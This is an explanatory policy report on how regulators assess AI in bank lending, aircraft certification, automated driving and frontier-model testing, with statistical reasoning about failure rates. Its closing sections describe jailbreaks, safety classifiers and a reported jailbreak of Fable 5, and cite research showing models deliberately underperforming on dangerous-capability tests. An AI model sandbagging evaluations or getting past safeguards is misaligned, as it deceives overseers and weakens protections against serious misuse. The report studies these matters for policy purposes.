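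The OCC's framework has sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) says the framework sets no expectations for banks, and that they need not use it to assess themselves. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework shows what examiners may consider, so banks' compliance staff will probably read it.

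**Risk tiers.** The OCC offers an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI by risk. The rating can depend on the consequences of failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee the system. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster lists other factors, including whether a decision is reversible and whether the bank can explain it. By these standards, the loan agent would be riskier if it refused applicants by itself than if a loan officer reviewed each file. Because each use is rated separately, a bank could have Alder in several tiers at once.

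**Testing.** The amount and frequency of testing, and who does it, depend on how material the system's use is. Examiners can draw on the principles of model validation, but banks may adapt them for systems that change quickly, give different answers to the same question or rely on a supplier's continuous updates. For the loan agent, this could mean running each test file many times and repeating the tests whenever Alder changes. Monitoring may also need to cover rare events that could do serious harm, because good average results can hide them.

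The OCC treats vendor risk, along with testing, documentation and internal audit, as part of assurance that controls keep working. A bank might review its privacy arrangements when the model or its provider changes, and report internally on *concentrations*, such as several important functions depending on Alder.

The OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the credit union regulator are also revising their guidance on suppliers in general. Under their September 2026 proposal, a bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal isn't final, and Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) lists 16 December as the comment deadline.

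Although a bank is liable, it has to negotiate access to the developer's files in its contract, and a small bank has little bargaining power with a large AI company. Lucy (2026), in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*, reports that the FDIC is in early talks with trade groups about a body to certify technology providers that pass voluntary checks. If such a body examined Alder, each bank could rely on its findings about the base model and concentrate on its own agent.

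### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, apply to all lenders, not only banks. A lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision on a completed application. If it refuses a consumer, it must give the specific principal reasons, either in the notice or on request. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered, even if their connection with repayment isn't obvious to the applicant.

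A lender that uses a scorecard can find the reasons for a denial by arithmetic. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, it may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. In this invented example, the pass mark is 160.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 55 | 35 |
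| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **165** | **65** |

The main reasons are that the applicant is using too much of their available credit and has not been in their job long enough.

The loan agent has no such table. It reads the documents and writes a recommendation. If the bank asks why it recommended refusal, the agent will write a plausible explanation, but that explanation is also model output and may not match what drove the recommendation. Suppose the agent gives low income as the reason. The bank can test this by raising the income in the file, changing nothing else, and running the case 100 times. If the agent still recommends refusal in 95 of those runs, low income probably wasn't the principal reason.

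Even if Alder predicted defaults better than any scorecard the bank has ever used, the bank would break the rule if it sent even one applicant reasons that were not the real ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in a 2022 circular that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. That duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circular. A crude model that refuses everyone who earns less than a fixed amount would meet the duty more easily, because its reasons are clear, but it may predict repayment badly.

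Having a loan officer make the decision solves only part of this. The stated reasons must then relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. An officer who reads the file and reaches their own view can supply those reasons, but one who approves the agent's recommendation after a few seconds probably can't.

### Evidence about discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age. A lender that treats applicants differently because of their race plainly breaks it. Under the *effects test*, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the practice served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

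An accurate model can also fail this test. Suppose one model approves 60 percent of applicants in one group and 42 percent in another, while a second model predicts defaults almost as well and approves 60 and 52 percent. A lender that kept the first model would have trouble showing that it needed to.

A closed base model is easier to examine for discrimination than for conceptual soundness, because much of the evidence of discrimination comes from outputs. The bank can compare approval rates, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in a name or neighbourhood, without access to Alder's weights. The main obstacle is often the bank's own data. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so they have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

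Federal agencies have retreated from the effects test since 2025. In April of that year President Trump ordered them to give low priority to claims based on the test, and in July the OCC removed the test from its examinations. In November the consumer bureau proposed to delete it from Regulation B, arguing that the statute doesn't authorise it. The proposal did not change the duty to give reasons. The OCC (2025) also decided to replace fixed examination requirements for community banks, such as a fair-lending risk assessment in every cycle, with tailored examinations.

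A lender that stops testing for unequal effects would still risk legal claims. The Supreme Court recognised claims based on such effects in housing cases in 2015, and states have their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts about its automated underwriting. Among other things, the state said that a variable based on the average default rate at an applicant's college put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

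### Several supervisors for one bank

A financial group may have to explain Alder to several authorities. The OCC examines a national bank, while the Federal Reserve supervises its parent company. If the bank has more than $10 billion in assets, the consumer bureau oversees its compliance with federal consumer law.

State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and that in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. A state bank could therefore get questions from that playbook from one examiner and a different list from the FDIC or the Federal Reserve, though much of the content is likely to overlap.

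Securities regulators require different evidence, and a validation file on loan defaults would be of little use to them. If the group's brokerage arm uses Alder to recommend investments to ordinary customers, the firm must show that each recommendation is in the customer's best interest and keep the required records of its communications. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

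### Whether silence on generative AI helps banks

The case for leaving generative AI out of the April guidance is that the old approach suited it poorly. The *American Banker* opinion article argues that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty about compliance and slowed careful deployment. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely. Detailed guidance might also be out of date within months.

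The same opinion article argues that the danger lies in removing a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests generative AI and who challenges the results. They were already doing so in routine examinations by June 2026, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). By October, three leading US regulators were asking banks about advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

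Others worry more about the public than about the banks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to do the opposite of what the federal agencies are doing. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

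It seems sensible for the agencies not to prescribe methods while the technology is changing this quickly, but their silence about records is harder to defend. They could tell banks to log the version of the base model, keep their test results and save the evidence behind each refusal, without tying them to a particular technique. Without such a list, a large bank can hire specialists to guess what examiners will want, but a smaller one may not find out until the examination, when it's too late to create the missing logs.

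## Safety engineering and accident rates: aircraft and road vehicles

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, using evidence that covers individual lines of software. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government learns about driving software largely from crashes. A trained model fits neither system well. The aviation method assumes that engineers can explain why each piece of code is there, and a fleet must drive so many miles to establish its death rate that the model may change several times before then.

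### Failure limits for aircraft

Airliner designers list the ways each function could fail and grade each failure by its effects. The grade determines how often the failure is allowed to happen and how strictly the firm must develop any software that could cause it.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
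| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to cope | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

Regulators derived the strictest limit from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. This suggested a limit of one accident per 10 million flight hours for all such failures together. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, so the limit for each was one per billion flight hours. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

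Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break from the history of similar pumps. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming mistake causes a fault only under particular conditions, but it causes the same fault every time they occur. Aviation rules therefore require a strict development process for software instead of a measured failure rate. The usual standard is DO-178C, which both US and European regulators accept.

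DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to code and tests. Suppose a requirement calls for a warning whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes a line that checks both conditions. Testers then try three cases. The warning should go off when the aircraft is low with the gear up, but not when it is low with the gear down or high with the gear up. These cases show that changing either condition alone changes the result.

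*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have run. If no test runs a particular line, either someone forgot a test or the line does something no requirement calls for. Level A software needs the most thorough tests of every decision in the code. At Level C the tests only have to run every statement, and Level D has no structural coverage requirement.

### Why a trained network does not fit

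In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain where this chain fails for machine learning. A network that finds the runway in a camera image can illustrate their points.

1. Engineers can require the network to find a runway from three miles away in daylight. They can't write the more detailed requirements that would normally come next, because nobody can specify which patterns of pixels make up a runway. The training images have to supply that information.
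2. Training produces a large set of weights. No reviewer can point to the weights that meet a given requirement, or find the ones that meet none.
3. Every image exercises all of the network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. The measure no longer reveals untested behaviour.
4. Tests at 499 and 501 feet show how the gear warning treats its limit. A correct answer on one runway image is much weaker evidence about the next, which might show a wet runway at dusk.
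5. The firm trains the network on powerful computers and then converts it to run on small ones in the aircraft. The conversion can alter the outputs, so the firm must check that the installed copy still behaves like the original.

The difficulty is that a trained network's responses come from correlations in its training data, which no engineer wrote down as rules. Randomness is not the problem, because Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the network responds consistently to similar inputs.

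### What aviation regulators propose

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to replace the missing links with *learning assurance*, a documented process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns. The applicant sets quality requirements for the data, records how it produced each version of the model, and tests the model on separate data that reflect real operating conditions. The applicant must also put numerical bounds on how well the model will perform on new inputs.

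The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) focuses more on the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the range of inputs the data cover. Applicants then show that the installed system meets these requirements. The FAA has criticised the draft industry standard for concentrating on the development process instead.

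This difference would matter to an avionics firm that wanted to use Alder. Like the bank, the firm could test Alder's outputs but could not document its training data. The FAA's approach would therefore be easier to follow with a closed base model, although the firm would still have to show that its own data covered every valid input. That is feasible when the inputs are a few instrument readings, but very hard when they are open-ended language.

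The first case the FAA accepted was a compact neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The network is Level D software, and the pilot can ignore its recommendation. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. In an *issue paper*, which settles a novel certification question for a particular project, the FAA agreed how this evidence could meet the existing rules. The case is encouraging for small networks with a narrow job, but it is weak evidence about a base model, because Collins had a conventional algorithm for the same task and could presumably check the network's answers against it.

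None of the three main proposals for machine learning in aircraft has become a finished standard or a binding rule.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out principles rather than certification requirements. It favours starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in service. The first approvals will be for learned AI. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) noted that the agency gives no dates for any milestone. In the meantime, the FAA decides case by case. A research report published in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, though its research ended in September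 2024.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, Bailey (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not list the second among its recent work. EASA had also published a proposed third issue of its technical guidance in June.

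The joint industry standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides, gave a target publication date of June 2026. By October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European standards body's page for the group, listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in mid-2027. The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

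EASA, too, will not at first accept machine learning in Level A or B items, and it has limited early applications to models that learn offline from labelled examples. Developers train most base models largely on unlabelled text and images and then refine them with reinforcement learning, so Alder would probably fail that condition even in a minor cockpit function. Freezing one version of Alder would prevent updates, but its training would probably still not meet the condition.

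### Cars: makers certify and the government investigates

US carmakers certify their vehicles to federal standards that cover things such as brakes, lights and airbags. By law these standards must be objective, so they typically describe a test and a measurable result. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no federal safety rule for automated driving is in force. The carmaker that uses Alder therefore doesn't have to certify that Alder can tell when to brake, though it must certify the brakes themselves.

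In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA planned to address unreasonable risks from early deployments by using its powers to investigate defects and order remedies. In December 2025, for example, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. A regulator that waited for injuries before acting might have missed that fault.

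The agency also requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The third amendment to the order that sets this requirement took effect in June 2025, according to release notes from Waymo (2025). In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew the requirement for three years, with changes to reduce the burden on companies and focus on information critical to safety. The reports let the agency look for patterns across fleets, but crash counts do not show whether the carmaker's software or the underlying base model caused the crashes.

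States decide who may operate driverless vehicles on their roads. In California, a company needs permits from both the motor vehicle department and the utilities commission to carry paying passengers. The state can withdraw permission, as it did from the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. Other states require much less. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority and is meant to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

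### The United Nations regulation

Countries that require approval before sale have had to decide what evidence to accept for driving software. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely matched texts on 24 June 2026. One is a regulation for members of a 1958 agreement, including the European Union, Britain and Japan, which recognise one another's approvals. The other is a template for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, which each decide how to use it. Both cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, even if a person must sometimes take over.

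The binding text, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) started a six-month objection period. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object.

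Its central requirement is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some developers of frontier models have also begun to write safety cases. For the Alder car, the main claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk on city streets in dry weather. A supporting claim would be that it stops for pedestrians at night. The carmaker would back the supporting claim with track tests, road trials and simulations, along with reasons to trust the simulator. If Alder changed, the carmaker would have to work out which of these results still applied.

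The maker must also have a safety management system, meaning procedures for controlling risk throughout the vehicle's life, and submit it to audits. After approval it must monitor its vehicles, report significant safety events and give the authorities access to recorded driving data. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, a co-chair explains that the rules depend more on these elements than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

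The general standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Britain proposes the same standard for its own law. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation, explains that this is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents still thought the standard too low, and many people found it ambiguous. It is also hard to measure, because crash statistics describe the drivers who are on the road, and an authority has to judge what a careful driver would have done.

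That flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes decisions depend heavily on the skill of the authority's reviewers. A lenient decision in one country would also apply in countries that recognise its approvals.

The United States is unlikely to copy the text into law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that members of the 1998 agreement should begin a domestic process to adopt all or part of an approved text, or give written notice of why they can't. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the country almost certainly will not adopt it, and contrasts its broad qualitative requirements with the specific, objective standards that US law demands. NHTSA could still include the ideas in voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it invited comments, open until July 2027, on topics for new guidance that include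 safety cases and safety management.

Negotiators are already working on problems that a base model would make worse. GlobalAutoRegs has summarized their October 2026 papers, including one from Japan on cars in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to see why the model made a decision, reproduce it or find the cause of a crash. In another paper, Britain considers allowing a driving system to be approved once, as a separate unit, and then installed in many types of vehicle. This would avoid repeated assessments, but suppliers might withhold information from carmakers, and legal responsibility could become unclear. The approval would still cover only the driving system built on Alder, not Alder itself.

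### How many miles it takes

A record without failures can still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent.

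Testing alone would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, to show a rate of one such failure per billion flight hours. Aviation therefore depends heavily on tracing and analysis, and losing these methods for trained networks is serious.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a company's cars would have to drive without a death before it could say with 95 percent confidence that they were at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

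Safety is easiest to demonstrate when a company's vehicles have had no deaths. To estimate a death rate to within 20 percent, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, since the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, which is at or near the lower of RAND's two figures. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of these cars, the upper bound on the death rate would be 3 divided by 270 million, or 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate that RAND used. But in January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another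 car died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a count that ignores fault includes it. With one death, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by 270 million, or nearly 1.8 per 100 million miles, so the mileage is too small to settle how Waymo's death rate compares with the human rate.

Less severe crashes are common enough to support much firmer estimates. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. Those figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with an expected 1,026. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction would be between about 79 and 84 percent, allowing for random variation in Waymo's crash count.

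Crashes with serious injuries or deaths are much less common. Waymo's figures to March 2026 show 47 fewer of them, a reduction of 94 percent, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 82 to 99 percent, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

Errors in the comparison are a bigger worry than chance. Waymo does the analysis itself, and researchers have to estimate how many minor crashes human drivers don't report. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Research that included the insurer Swiss Re, described by the Department for Transport, offers some outside support. It found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, although it relied on data from Waymo. The evidence is strong that these cars injure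 fewer people than average drivers do in the places where they operate, but it doesn't carry over to another company's cars or to snowy rural roads.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the system being tested stays the same, and Waymo has changed its software many times over those 270 million miles. Its fleet drove about 50 million of them between April and June 2026. If the Alder carmaker had a fleet that size and the base model changed every three months, a quarter without a death would give an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles for that version, more than five times the human rate in RAND's study. To use the miles from earlier versions, the carmaker would need separate evidence that the update hadn't made the driving worse.

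Near misses could provide some of that evidence, because they are much more common than crashes. A European Commission paper from the October talks, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested warning signs on a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with a score of 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. However, the dataset records human drivers, and a model that keeps a safe distance from every car may still fail to recognise an overturned lorry.

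### Language models already in cars and aviation

Carmakers first used large language models to talk with drivers and passengers. In 2024, Volkswagen added ChatGPT to its voice assistant to answer general questions, without giving it access to vehicle data. A wrong answer to such a question is usually harmless unless it distracts the driver.

Some companies now use related models for the driving itself. In December 2025 Waymo described a driving system that includes a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Waymo used Google's Gemini to train the model to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead, while a faster component processes sensor data. This is close to the hypothetical use of Alder, except that Waymo and Google share a parent company, so access to the base model is probably less of a problem. In China, Li Auto began offering customers a driver-assistance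 system in 2025 that uses a similar model to turn images and spoken instructions into driving actions, though the driver remains responsible.

Aviation uses language models mostly on the ground, to process documents and records. The FAA said in 2025 that it was using machine learning and language modelling to scan incident reports for signs of risk. No regulator appears to have approved a large language model to fly an aircraft, and EASA listed such models among the emerging technologies for discussion at a meeting in September 2026.

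For AI tools that aviation firms use in their own work, EASA suggests that the evidence required should depend on whether anyone checks the output. If a mechanic asks Alder how tight a bolt should be and then confirms the figure in the manual, the tool may need no formal qualification. If the mechanic relies on Alder's answer without checking it, the firm would have to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

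## Capability tests and company safety frameworks: the frontier model itself

Regulators of devices, banks and vehicles want evidence about a product in a particular use. Developers of frontier models also test the base model before anyone has settled on a use for it, and the European Union and two US states legally require parts of this work. Developers test mainly for rare but enormous harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

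### Tests for dangerous capabilities

In a capability test, evaluators measure how far a model can get with a task that malicious users could use to cause harm. For hacking, they can build a copy of a vulnerable network and let the model try to break in. Biological weapons are harder to test because completing the task would be dangerous. Evaluators use written laboratory problems instead, or run an *uplift trial*, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. In one such trial in 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked participants to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The plans scored 25 percent on average without a model and 63 percent with Claude Opus 4. The trial was small, and it didn't test whether participants could carry out their plans. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out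 a need for them.

If Alder breaks into the test network, that is strong evidence that it has the ability, unless its training data included the solution. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because the evaluators could have written poor prompts, given it too few tools or stopped too soon.

The number of attempts strongly affects whether a model succeeds at least once. If Alder succeeds at a certain break-in once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who runs 100 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 failures rule out only success rates above about 3 percent, and only for the methods the evaluator tried.

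A model may also do badly on purpose. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that leading models could fail questions about dangerous knowledge when told to, while still doing well on ordinary ones. A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model also fails much easier versions of the task, even after evaluators have trained and equipped it as well as a determined attacker could.

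### Tests of safeguards

A capable model may still be safe to release if users can't use its dangerous abilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

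Some of Fable's safeguards come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Others are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past them should reach only harmless material.

Testers look for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting round the safeguards. A minor jailbreak unlocks something that was unlikely to do harm anyway, a narrow one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers searched for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access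 to Fable 5* (2026), though the company said someone probably would eventually.

Finding a jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards can be bypassed, but not how serious the bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. No agreed scale existed in June, when the US government had to judge a jailbreak of Fable.

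If a classifier blocks a technique 99 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker still has an even chance of getting through within about 70 attempts. But that many attempts are easier to notice, so the block rate is stronger evidence if the developer also monitors use.

### Frameworks, incident reports and safety cases

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. It typically lists the capabilities the company will test for, the level at which each becomes serious, and the safeguards the company must have before it continues developing or deploying the model. A reader can check whether the company followed its plan. But the company chooses the levels and can change them, so a framework is evidence of the company's procedures more than of the model's safety.

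Incident reports come from real use, so they can reveal dangers that no evaluator thought of. But they depend on someone noticing the incident and linking it to the model, so an absence of reports is reassuring only if detection is good.

A safety case, the structured argument that UN vehicle rules require for driving software, can combine these pieces. The main claim for Alder might be that its release does not much increase the risk of a serious cyberattack. The developer could support this by arguing that Alder can't give an attacker much help, and the central evidence would be that Alder fails the capability tests. Once Alder passes those tests, the developer has to argue instead that the safeguards will hold and that the developer can catch misuse quickly. This argument is harder to make convincingly because it has to cover attackers who adapt, but developers increasingly need it as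 models improve. Writing it out at least lets a reviewer see which assumption would do the most damage if it were wrong.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European and Californian laws are in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
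| Main threshold | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The Department of Financial Services |
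| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European duties go furthest. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

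The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories test for four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. By the time a model goes on the market, they normally send the AI Office a report, similar to a safety case, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The code also calls for outside evaluators in most cases, which partly addresses the concern about companies grading themselves.

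SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. The state does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer could comply by following a weak framework.

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to SB 53, with a few important differences. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to file disclosures as well as publish risk documents and report incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that large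 developers are now defined by revenue instead of computing power.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) highlights the broad power of New York's financial regulator to write and enforce rules under the Act. The regulator also supervises state-chartered banks, so it could receive the safety documents of Alder's developer while its examiners question a bank about a loan agent built on Alder. The documents would help the examiners very little because they would cover catastrophic risks rather than lending.

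None of the three laws makes a developer wait for approval before release.

### The June 2026 order

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began planning a review of such models. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the president first considered a 90-day review window but cut it to 30 days after industry leaders argued that the longer one would slow American companies relative to China.

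President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for that decision while the model is still in development. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

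The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. It also covers only part of what the European code does, since the benchmark concerns cyberattacks and not biological weapons or loss of control. Because the benchmark is classified, a hospital or bank that relies on a model cannot check the result.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

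Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that day, three days after Fable went on the market.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, presented the government's case. He said the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor software flaws.

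In a later, fuller account, Anthropic said the technique had led Fable to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried could write the same exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

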